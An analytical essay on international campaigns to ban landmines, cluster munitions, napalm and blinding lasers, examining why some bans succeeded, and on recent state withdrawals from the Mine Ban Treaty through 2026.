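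Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, interprets the campaigners' approach as an immanent critique, which compares an institution's own principles with its results. The campaigners accepted the British army's claim to fight within the law and to choose weapons that spared civilians, and then showed what those weapons had left behind. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), Petrova argued that the British government had trapped itself by defending its weapons on humanitarian grounds, and that the prospect of credit for moral leadership then led it to support a ban.

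The timing supports both halves of this explanation. Britain went on defending the M85 for five months after the study appeared, so the evidence was not enough by itself. On 28 May 2008, two days before the conference adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown told his negotiators to support a ban that included the weapons still in British service. By then Britain would have had to defend the M85 publicly and almost alone, using a figure that few people at the conference still believed.

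Britain also got a provision it badly wanted, Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty, even if those countries might use cluster munitions. A British officer can therefore serve in a joint headquarters while American aircraft drop cluster munitions. Britain still may not use the weapon itself, or expressly ask for it when the choice of munition is entirely Britain's. Members must also do their best to discourage others from using it.

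This was a concession, because a member of a coalition rarely has "exclusive control" over the choice of munition, and the article allows much that falls short of it. Campaigners and some governments have disagreed ever since about whether a member may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory or move them across it. But the clause removed the strongest practical reason for a NATO member to stay out. Without it, Britain might well have kept its M85 shells and continued to object.

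### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, hold that states give up only the weapons they no longer need. On this view, the campaigners for both treaties were asking states for something they were already willing to do.

This is slightly awkward for the campaigners, who had spent years arguing that mines were nearly useless, because the more convincing Blagden's study is, the stronger the realist explanation looks. But armies had not scrapped their mines on their own. In January 1994 the experts had unanimously defended them, so even if the weapon was of little use, someone first had to make the armies reconsider its value.

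Cluster munitions are a harder case for the realists, because some armies that gave them up did not regard them as worthless. An annex to *M85* records that Norway's 53,000 cluster shells made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition. Britain fired the M85 in a war only five years before giving it up. According to Borrie, France withdrew a shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions from service when it signed the treaty.

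Petrova rejects the realist view and argues that the two treaties have restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. If that is right, it counts against the realists, because a ban on useless weapons would not have restrained American policy.

A weaker version of the realist claim still holds. States did give up weapons that had real uses, but mostly when they thought they could manage without them. Norway, Britain and France could afford replacements, and in 2008 none of them expected to fight a land war at home. Finland, which stocked the M85, and Poland, which made similar submunitions, had more reason to worry about such a war and never joined the cluster munition treaty. The campaigns changed which weapons governments were willing to give up, but a government that feels more threatened can change its mind again.

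### Do the bans make other weapons respectable?

Other critics think that the campaigns asked for too little. Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, argues that the campaigns succeeded because they fitted the language that Western governments were already using to justify their military interventions and new high-technology weapons. Condemning mines because they can't discriminate between soldiers and civilians can make guided missiles look humane. Cooper adds that while mines and cluster munitions became scandalous, the much larger trade in major conventional weapons came to seem relatively normal.

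The campaigners' own documents give this objection some support. To convince soldiers they could do without mines, the ICRC's study recommended machine guns and fragmentation charges linked to sensors, with a human deciding when to fire. A 2025 notice from Norwegian People's Aid recommends replacing cluster munitions with modern high-explosive shells, guided munitions and sensor-fuzed weapons. It is hard to see how either organization could have avoided this, because an army asked to give up a weapon will want to know what to use instead, and the answer will be another weapon.

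But the treaties did not exempt weapons just for being new. In 2003 American newspapers described a sensor-guided cluster bomb made by Textron as "civilian friendly" and more humane. The 2008 treaty bans that bomb too, because it carries too many submunitions and they are too light. The negotiators considered a weapon's effects and its number of submunitions as well as its precision.

Petrova agrees with the critics that the campaigns left the laws of war fundamentally unchanged. But in her view, they took decisions about the use of force away from a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats and opened them to public argument, where civilians' safety counted as well as the state's. That doesn't refute Cooper, since a public argument can end in approval of guided bombs. His claim about the arms trade is less certain, because governments had strong commercial and strategic reasons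 to keep selling aircraft and missiles and would probably have done so without any campaign against mines.

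## Were visible victims necessary, and were they enough?

Mines and cluster munitions became scandals, while many other weapons that kill and injure civilians did not. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that international campaigns do best when the issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear causal chain leads to someone responsible. *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise* describes the same pattern in human rights work, where most successful campaigns have concerned death, torture or discrimination, with a state as the culprit.

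A mine fits most of this closely. When a child steps on one and loses a leg, nobody needs an expert to see the cause. The last link, to whoever is responsible, is weaker because people often don't know who laid a mine, and the army or faction that did may no longer exist. Campaigners got around this by blaming the weapon, which de Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander objected to, and by asking every government to give it up, regardless of who had laid a particular mine.

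Keck and Sikkink described what helps a campaign. Their claim is easy to confuse with two much stronger ones. The first is that states never ban a weapon unless the public has seen its victims, which a single ban without visible victims would disprove. The second is that states will ban a weapon once the public has seen its victims. A counterexample to this would be a weapon that stayed legal even though it injured many people and outsiders knew about the injuries.

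### Napalm and cluster munitions in the 1970s

States began negotiating the CCW in 1978 with a list of seven types of weapon. The convention they adopted in 1980 covered three: weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons such as napalm, a thickened gasoline that sticks to the skin as it burns. It did not cover cluster munitions, although American aircraft had dropped them in huge numbers in Southeast Asia.

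Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, asked why napalm got a protocol and cluster munitions did not. The two weapons make a good comparison because both cause terrible injuries and the same delegates discussed them in the same meetings. Neither was obsolete, since American forces had used both on a large scale in Vietnam.

Rosert's answer is salience, meaning the amount of attention an issue gets. She measured it by counting passages about each weapon in the New York Times and the Guardian from the start of 1945 to 10 October 1980, the day states adopted the CCW. She did the same with records from the ICRC, the UN General Assembly and the CCW negotiations. In the newspaper coverage, she also counted reports of protests and public statements, which she calls mobilization, and statements that blamed someone for making, selling or using the weapon, which she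 calls social pressure.

| What Rosert counted | Napalm compared with cluster munitions |
|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 times as much |
| Mobilization | 14 times as much |
| Social pressure | 8 times as much |
| Attention in UN General Assembly debates | 20.6 times as much |

Ratios like these don't show what caused what, since protests also make news, so Rosert looked at the order of events. During the Korean War, daily UN communiqués mentioned napalm as one weapon among others. This went on for a year before anyone in the papers blamed its users, and for almost two years before the first protests. Then one article described a napalm victim in detail. Letters to the editor and church statements followed, from people who had read about napalm for months without knowing what it did.

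That episode is the study's best evidence for the power of a visible victim. The main change from the month before was that readers now had a description of the injury, while the war and the weapon were the same.

Interest in napalm fell when the Korean War ended, but it revived easily in the 1960s because the weapon was already familiar. The philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked its use in Vietnam in a letter to the New York Times in 1963, and the first antiwar demonstration to mention napalm took place in April 1965. From 1967 to 1970 the two papers published more about protests against napalm than about its use in the war. The famous photograph of children running from a napalm strike at Trang Bang appeared only in 1972, when the protests were already declining.

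Cluster munitions never had a moment like the one in Korea. In the coverage Rosert studied, no report of an antiwar demonstration mentioned them. Coverage of them rose briefly in 1967 and peaked in 1978, when the papers reported that Israel had used American cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon. There were no further developments in that story, and the papers stopped covering it.

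The papers linked both weapons to Vietnam and to the same users, and in both cases most of the victims they mentioned were civilians. But articles on napalm described fire and burns, while those on cluster munitions rarely named a specific injury. As the table shows, napalm attracted blame roughly in proportion to the attention it got, but about twice as much protest as the attention alone would predict. Rosert attributes part of this to readers' existing fear of burning.

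The imbalance carried over into diplomacy. UN Secretary-General U Thant called for limits on napalm in 1970, and the UN published a report solely on napalm in 1972 under his successor, Kurt Waldheim. Neither man made an issue of cluster munitions. The ICRC put both weapons on the agenda of its expert talks, and seven states led by Sweden proposed banning both. This helped for a while, and delegates at the second session spent a much larger share of their time on cluster munitions. At Lugano in 1976 the proposal met resistance, and its sponsors turned to weapons on which agreement looked possible. In the end only Mexico pressed for a rule on cluster munitions.

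Napalm's supporters continued to resist restrictions. One delegate had compared a treaty without a rule on incendiary weapons to a fire brigade that had forgotten its hose. The Soviet Union would accept a protocol on these weapons only if the United States did, and the United States dropped its opposition in the last days of the conference.

Rosert doesn't claim that attention is enough to create a new norm or that it matters in every case. She expects her findings to apply mainly where outsiders press reluctant governments on an ethical question that the public can follow. The 1980 convention also restricted mines, though hardly anyone had then counted the civilians they injured. A weapon could evidently be weakly restricted without a famous photograph, and her comparison of napalm with cluster munitions can't explain how.

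Rules against other weapons may also have helped cluster munitions escape regulation more directly. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK) summary of Rosert's dissertation, describes a model in which a rule against one weapon helps another escape regulation. Rosert tested the model on cluster munitions, with the rules on incendiary weapons and mines as the possible obstacles. The last stage of the CCW talks fits the model, because delegates were too busy with existing drafts to revive a proposal that had dropped off the agenda.

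### Were visible victims enough?

Cluster munitions in the 1970s show that a weapon can injure a great many people without leading to a rule against it. But so few outsiders saw these victims that the case is a poor test of whether *visible* victims are enough.

Napalm is a better test. Its victims were among the most visible of any war, and the result was a partial ban, adopted five years after the Vietnam War ended. The protocol prohibits using incendiary weapons against civilians and limits their use against military targets in populated areas, but armies may still own napalm and drop it on enemy troops.

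Mines are the best test, because campaigners drew attention to the same victims in two forums and won a ban in only one. Governments at the CCW review conference of 1995 and 1996 had the surgeons' reports, the photographs and the survivors in front of them, but they only tightened the restrictions. Sixteen months later, a different conference adopted a ban. Diana's visits had made the victims more visible in the meantime, but that can't have changed the result, since the major powers that had opposed a ban in Geneva still refused to sign one. The result changed because the ban's supporters no longer needed those powers' agreement.

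### A ban without victims

The review conference that opened in Vienna in September 1995 was meant mainly to strengthen the rules on mines and consider a protocol on laser weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it completed only the second task. The conference banned by consensus a laser weapon that had never blinded anyone in battle, but the thousands of people who had lost limbs to mines were not enough to get agreement on mines that autumn.

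Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs. A blinding laser is a weapon aimed at the eye. The eye's lens focuses the beam on the retina, and the beam can destroy the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, traces American work on such weapons back to 1975 and 1976. By the 1990s there were versions for vehicles and several that a soldier could carry.

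In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but this first attempt at a ban failed for lack of interest. A few states that wanted the weapon objected, and most of the others thought it was science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an inside account by one of the ICRC's senior lawyers, is the main source for what happened next.

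The ICRC had no patients to examine, so it held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to make these weapons in quantity and whether the weapons would really blind people. The second covered the technical and medical details. At the third, they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a rule said it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last, they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most wanted a specific treaty rule.

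The principle of distinction, which was so useful against mines, did not help here because a soldier can aim a laser at one enemy and hit nobody else. The ICRC had to rely on the rule against unnecessary suffering, and Doswald-Beck found that many officials had trouble accepting any limit on what one soldier may do to another in combat.

In September 1994 the ICRC put its findings into an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?* Laser weapons had no victims, so the cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Blind Union, the Blinded Veterans Association and the World Medical Association joined the call for a ban. These groups could speak about blindness from experience or medical practice, though none of their members had lost their sight to a laser weapon.

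Events in 1995 made the danger look much closer. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in Southeast Asia, promising in its leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind a person up to a kilometer away. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer put the problem off to the distant future. The weapons were also a sign that blinding lasers would spread quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recalls the ICRC telling the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and argues that this persuaded armies they would be better off if nobody had them.

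### Why the United States changed its position

Twenty-five countries supported a protocol at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the consensus rule its objection alone could have blocked it. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying "we do not believe that such a protocol is advisable".

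Members of Congress were already writing to the administration to support a ban. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programs, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. On 31 July, 51 senators and representatives signed another letter. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support negotiations against them. Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that this was a major change of policy.

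Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage that followed and the ICRC's own contacts with prompting the review. Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC and Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, so the two fullest accounts come from campaigning organizations. The prospect of facing cheap Chinese lasers may have mattered as much to the Pentagon. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up than most weapons, because they work only in a direct line of sight and the army did not yet depend on them, although some American military studies called them highly effective.

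The United States got a narrow text in return. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. The protocol that states adopted on 13 October 1995 instead bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently. This wording closely follows Perry's announcement. Rangefinders and lasers aimed at optical equipment stay legal, even if they blind someone incidentally. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections. When states debated how to define blindness, one delegation wanted a precise figure, partly to help its weapons designers.

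Less than three weeks after states approved the ban in Vienna, a US Army legal memorandum claimed that they had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, and that blinding individuals was still allowed. Perry rejected this reading the following May. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever used the weapons in armed conflict.

So states can ban a weapon that has no visible victims. But the laser ban owed a good deal to the victims of mines. France and others had called the review conference because of mines, and Sweden had to press persistently to get a possible new protocol into the mandate. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union each endorsed a laser ban in a resolution on landmines. Without the people injured by mines, there would probably have been no conference in 1995 to adopt the laser protocol.

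### Which harms do leading organizations take up?

Campaigns also depend on who runs them. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, points out that for every weapon campaigners have got banned since the early 1990s, they have ignored at least one comparable weapon. She compares mines and blinding lasers with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had no serious campaign against them at the time. She explains the difference by the choices of a few very well-connected organizations, above all the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. When they adopt an issue, smaller groups follow, and when they decline, the issue tends to make no progress.

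Armies use depleted uranium, a dense metal left over from making nuclear fuel, in shells that pierce tanks. The shells leave toxic, slightly radioactive dust. A coalition that had been lobbying for a ban since 2003 estimated that 400,000 kilograms of the metal had been used in Iraq alone. Iraqi doctors and families reported cancers and birth defects. Carpenter writes on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that such testimony was abundant, but that researchers had done few large studies of the affected population. Leading organizations prefer issues where they have both testimony and statistics, and where the cause of the harm is clear. The coalition's own coordinator, Doug Weir, said the main question was how far civilians were being exposed.

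The campaign against depleted uranium therefore had people who said it had hurt them, but not the short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink describe. A mine victim can show that a mine caused the injury, but someone with cancer in Basra can't show that the dust caused it, and in many cases it may not have. A chemist who had worked with similar metals replied under the post that the hazard might be smaller than campaigners thought.

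The coalition was also poorly connected to the groups that had worked on mines. Most of its members had ties to the antinuclear and environmental movements instead. This began to change after Norway funded the coalition in 2009 and the Dutch peace organization PAX became closely involved. Weir said PAX's contacts had made a big difference to "getting a seat in various rooms". Carpenter saw growing support in nonbinding UN resolutions, but when she wrote, neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch had made the issue a priority.

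It is hard to say how much of this neglect the organizations caused. If Human Rights Watch stayed away from the issue because the medical evidence was weak, then the weak evidence was the underlying cause. Carpenter's explanation also fits poorly with the 1970s, when the ICRC put cluster munitions on the agenda but they still escaped regulation.

Autonomous weapons, by contrast, had no victims and, in 2011, no serious campaign against them, but in April 2013 a coalition that included leading disarmament groups launched one. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium, which was said to be harming thousands of people already.

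Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, think the big organizations have less control than Carpenter suggests. They studied six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, links between websites and the careers of individual campaigners. The same small group of specialists repeatedly held senior positions, often after moving between organizations. These specialists had spent years learning UN procedure and the law of war, and looked for new issues where they could use that knowledge. On this account, the start of a campaign depends less on the number of people hurt than on whether experienced staff have time and want to claim the issue before a rival does.

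That unflattering picture explains when a campaign starts better than whether it succeeds. A specialist can start a campaign without victims, but to get governments to agree, the laser campaign also needed a recognizable injury and a change in American policy.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases. Most entries are judgments, and someone else could reasonably fill in several differently.

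| Case | Victims visible? | Distinctive injury? | Leading organizations engaged? | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, 1970s | Many injured, few seen | Seldom described | ICRC, for a time | High | No rule |
| Napalm, 1970s | Yes | Yes, burns | ICRC and UN secretaries-general | High | Restrictions |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Yes, blindness | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | Disputed, not yet in wide use | Ban on use and transfer |
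| Mines in the CCW, 1995–96 | Yes | Yes, lost feet and legs | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | Modest, but widely stocked | Tighter restrictions |
| Mines in the Ottawa Process, 1997 | Yes | Yes | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | The same | Ban |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Partly, duds injure much as mines do | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | Considerable | Ban |
| Depleted uranium, to about 2014 | Testimony, but cause uncertain | No | Not as a priority | High against tanks | No binding rule |
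| Autonomous weapons, to 2011 | None | No | Not seriously | Potentially high | No rule |

Every case that ended in a ban had an injury that people could easily picture and at least one leading organization. The failed attempt to ban mines in the CCW also had both, so together they were not enough. Leaving aside the mine talks of 1995 and 1996, four cases produced either a ban or, for napalm, restrictions. All of them except lasers had visible victims.

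Lasers also differ in that almost no army had any to destroy, while dozens had to destroy stocks of mines or cluster munitions. In this small set of cases, states gave up weapons they already relied on only after the victims had become visible. The one ban without victims came before armies relied on the weapon. Early action may have substituted for victims, because there were fewer owners to persuade.

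The laser ban shows that visible victims aren't strictly necessary, but one case doesn't show how often a campaign without them would succeed. To estimate that, we would need to include the proposed weapons bans that everyone has since forgotten, and scholars mostly study campaigns that became large enough to notice. Knowing the result also makes it easy to decide that blindness was a "distinctive" injury and shrapnel wounds were not.

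The eight cases are also not independent of each other. The ICRC appears in six of the rows, the laser protocol depended on a conference about mines, and the cluster munition campaign copied the mine campaign's methods. A survey experiment could avoid some of these problems by showing one random group a victim's story and another only the statistics. But it would measure public opinion, and in 1995 more than 20 governments already favored a laser ban while one government's objection stood in the way.

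## Have the bans held now that some states are leaving?

The Mine Ban Treaty is now 29 years old and the Convention on Cluster Munitions is 18. Most members of both have stayed and kept their promises, even with a full-scale war in Europe since 2022. But five of Russia's neighbors have left the mine treaty, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the cluster munition convention. Ukraine has declared that the mine treaty doesn't bind it while it is fighting Russia.

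### Stockpiles, cleared land and casualties

The treaties' clearest achievement is the weapons their members have destroyed. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the ICBL's Landmine Monitor 2026, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Mines Action Canada (2026), summarizing Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. If armies had used all of those submunitions and 10 percent had failed to explode, the low end of estimates from recent wars, they would have left about 18 million duds.

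| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members, late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Countries and areas still contaminated | At least 65, some only suspected | 29 |
| Recorded casualties, 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| Recorded casualties, 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
| Civilian share, 2025 | 84% | 87% |

The mine column's casualties include people hurt by other explosive remnants of war, among them cluster munition duds.

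Clearing land takes much longer than destroying a stockpile. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of. The latest is Croatia, which finished in early 2026, 31 years after its war ended, according to ReliefWeb. Deminers worldwide cleared 163 square kilometers in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG). In Ukraine alone, about 132,000 square kilometers may be contaminated. The usual estimate for clearing Ukraine is several decades. Clearing the full area at the 2025 global pace would take 810 years, but surveys usually show that much of the suspected land is safe.

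Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, had the most mine casualties in 2025 and together accounted for half the world total. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Monitor's findings, gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar, where almost two-thirds of townships now have some contamination, and 1,602 for Syria.

Syria also explains most of the increase since 2024. Its count rose by 587 from the 1,015 casualties that Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* lists for 2024, while the world total rose by 650. Myanmar's count fell slightly. Syrians went home after the Assad government collapsed at the end of 2024, and many stepped on mines and shells left from a war that was largely over. The withdrawals did not cause the increase, since no state had left the mine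 treaty before the last week of 2025.

The longer record doesn't show a steady decline either. Between 1999 and 2024 the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties, including 47,904 deaths, according to the American news site Common Dreams. That is an average of about 6,370 casualties a year, and the 2025 total was about 9 percent higher. The average is only a rough guide because recording has varied a good deal between countries and years. It also doesn't measure how many people the 55 million destroyed mines would have injured.

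Cluster munition casualties more than tripled in 2025 to 1,063, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Better counting may explain part of the increase, because roughly 40 attacks in 2024 had no published casualty figures. The campaign's early case against the weapon relied heavily on duds, but in 2025 attacks caused 946 of the casualties and remnants only 117. The states known to have used cluster munitions in the Monitor's latest reporting period were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty. Cluster munitions were also used in Mali, a member, but nobody has established who used them. No member is known to have used, made or transferred the weapon since joining.

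That record is impressive, but it partly reflects who joined. Governments that expected to need cluster munitions in a war, such as those of Finland and Poland, could decline to join.

### Did the bans restrain states that never joined?

Campaigners say the mine ban also changed the behavior of governments outside it. The Norwegian People's Aid statement *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026) refers to a stigma "reaching far beyond States Parties alone". According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. A non-member that lays mines breaks no treaty, but it has to explain itself in public, its allies may refuse to handle the mines, and it will find fewer suppliers. Most of the time, a government might reasonably decide that mines aren't worth the trouble.

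But an army with no need for mines would have behaved the same way, and for most of this period neither the United States nor China had to hold a long front against an invading army. Only armies that had a use for mines can show whether stigma changed behavior.

Most of those cases are evidence that the stigma has not held. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Landmine Monitor 2026 also found new use by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 countries.

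Ukraine comes closest to a controlled comparison of the effect of treaty membership. It joined the mine treaty but never the cluster munition treaty, and it has used both weapons against the same enemy in the same war. The one difference membership made was that Ukraine felt obliged to write to the UN about its mines but not about its cluster munitions.

The 2025 fighting between Thailand and Cambodia provides some evidence for the stigma. Both countries belong to the mine treaty, and neither belongs to the cluster munition treaty. Thailand fired cluster munitions into Cambodia. The Monitor also found evidence of new mines along the border but could not confirm who had laid them. Whoever did evidently did not want to admit it. Because both countries are members of the mine treaty, this is only weak evidence about states that never joined.

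The stigma may also have affected manufacturers. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known producer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. Outsiders can't tell whether the company stopped because of the stigma or because it had no orders. But in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense, so any stigma wasn't enough to make it turn down a large order.

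Petrova argued in 2018 that the treaties had restrained American policy, but that has become harder to maintain. The restraint was probably real, since governments try to avoid bad publicity, but it seems to have been strong enough only to stop uses that an army didn't much care about.

### Transfers and withdrawals

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. The Monitor counted at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. The transfers did not break the cluster munition treaty because neither country belongs to it.

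In November 2024 the United States decided to also send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine, as a member of the mine treaty, had promised never to acquire any. The treaty's members met that month in Siem Reap, Cambodia, for a review conference. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), survivors there joined a protest against the decision and appear on the cover of the next year's Landmine Monitor.

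More cluster munitions may follow. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to transfer them to Ukraine, and the Monitor found signs that the United States intends to resume producing them.

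Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the CMC, said in a release by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) that this had already affected the mine treaty, and warned of "a wider domino effect". The dates are consistent with her claim, since Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. But the other four had never joined the cluster munition treaty, and all five feared Russia, so they might well have left the mine treaty whatever Lithuania had done. So far no other state has left the cluster munition treaty, and Vanuatu joined it in September 2025.

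None of the five is on the Monitor's list of countries with new mine use. They have regained the right to lay mines, but they destroyed their old stocks, so they will have to make or buy new ones first.

### Why Ukraine could not withdraw

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives every member the right to leave. A departing state must notify all the other members, the UN secretary-general and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

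The five were at peace, so they could leave lawfully. Even the campaigners accept this, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) describes the five states as "legally withdrawing". Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it was leaving too, but it was at war, and under Article 20 its withdrawal could not take effect until the war was over. On 18 July it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead.

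The treaty has no provision for suspension. The general law of treaties allows it in a few situations, including a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms their obligations. This is probably Ukraine's best argument, because few people expected a war of this size when it joined. But the argument is still weak, because a treaty about a weapon of war was plainly written with war in mind, its members promise to comply "under any circumstances", and Article 20 sets out the rule for a member that is at war when it wants to leave.

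The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. *States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), quotes the meeting's final report, which says that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine therefore remains bound. Countries including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia also sent formal objections to the UN secretary-general. NPA's Rune Dale-Andresen said that accepting the suspension would have "opened a back door" for governments to set aside such obligations in wartime, which is when civilians need them.

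The members' decision settled how they interpret the treaty, but it didn't remove the mines. Landmine Monitor 2026 lists Ukraine among the states that used mines.

### The case for mines on Russia's border

The governments that are leaving cite the growing military threat from Russia. Their underlying argument is much the same as the one President Clinton made about Korea, that mines can hold up a larger army until help arrives. The argument is stronger for the Baltic states than it was for Korea because they have little territory to give up, and a week's retreat might leave most of their population under occupation.

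Russia isn't bound by the treaty and uses mines freely. Ukraine's foreign ministry calls the result "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". In 1997 the ICRC could argue that a partial ban was worthwhile because it would make each member's own farmers safer whatever neighboring countries did. A Latvian minister might reply that this is true only as long as those neighbors don't invade.

These governments would also be mining their own soil, so they could map the minefields and would have to answer to their own voters for clearing them. Occupation kills civilians too. On this view, the ban protects people who will walk across a field after a war but lets an invading army reach other people sooner. The campaign's casualty figures can't settle that question because they leave out the people a minefield might protect.

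The most direct reply is that mines wouldn't slow the invader much. The ICRC and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies say the limited military utility of these weapons "has not changed" since 1997, and Tollefsen and Evans think it has shrunk. If they are right, there is no trade-off between the two groups of civilians. But this is the judgment of organizations that want the ban to survive. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) mentions military analysts who thought leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

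The ICRC's other argument doesn't depend on how well mines work. It told the members in December 2025 that treaties of this kind exist to protect people in wartime, so abandoning them to prepare for war is "the wrong choice". In an ICRC release on the cluster munition treaty, an ICRC official named Droege made the related point that the security situation keeps changing while the harm the weapons do to people stays the same. This is a good reason not to write exceptions into a treaty, but a government that expects an invasion within a few years will probably find it less persuasive.

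The promise to clean up afterward is the weakest part of the governments' case. Croatia needed 31 years to clear its known minefields, even though it had a functioning state and was at peace for nearly all that time. An army retreating under fire may not keep accurate maps of the mines it lays, and if the invader holds the ground, the defender can't clear it.

The national Red Cross societies of four of the leaving countries, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania, joined those of Denmark, Norway and Sweden in an ICRC statement against the weapon. The remaining governments responded more mildly. *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (Donmez, 2025) reports that delegates at the Geneva meeting, which 126 states attended, expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and that many asked the five to reconsider. All five left anyway. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, an editor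 of the Landmine Monitor, told reporters in Geneva that a few states' actions "concretely threaten the continued health of the convention".

Members of the cluster munition treaty held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) had asked them to condemn any use of cluster munitions by any state, including states outside the treaty. Members of the mine treaty held their annual meeting in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December, with Zambia presiding. On the opening day, the vice-president of the ICRC (2026) said that any use of anti-personnel mines "by anyone, anywhere" must be condemned, wording that covers Ukraine as well as Russia.

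### Do casualties in a country under attack strengthen the ban?

The withdrawals suggest that a norm based on civilian suffering weakens when people fear something they consider worse. The five governments could leave without denying that mines maim farmers and children, because they gave more weight to another danger.

Fear of Russia doesn't fully explain which states leave, though. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norway helped create both bans, so leaving would damage its reputation more than it would damage Latvia's. Norway is also much larger than Latvia and has only a short border to defend. One case isn't enough to tell whether reputation or geography mattered more.

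Injuries on a country's own territory are not enough to strengthen its support for a ban. Ukraine has recorded more cluster munition casualties than any other country for four years in a row, and Russia's mines have made it one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, yet it uses both weapons. Israel does not appear to have moved toward supporting a ban either. Iran hit it repeatedly with cluster munitions in 2026, but Israel is under contract to make them for the United States.

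The likely reason is that people under attack blame the attacker. Campaigners in the 1990s presented the mine itself as the enemy. That was easier in Cambodia, where the fighting was ending but the mines remained, than it is in Kharkiv, where people see a Russian mine primarily as a Russian crime. Casualties can then strengthen the case against Russia without strengthening the case against mines, and may even make people more willing to use mines in return.

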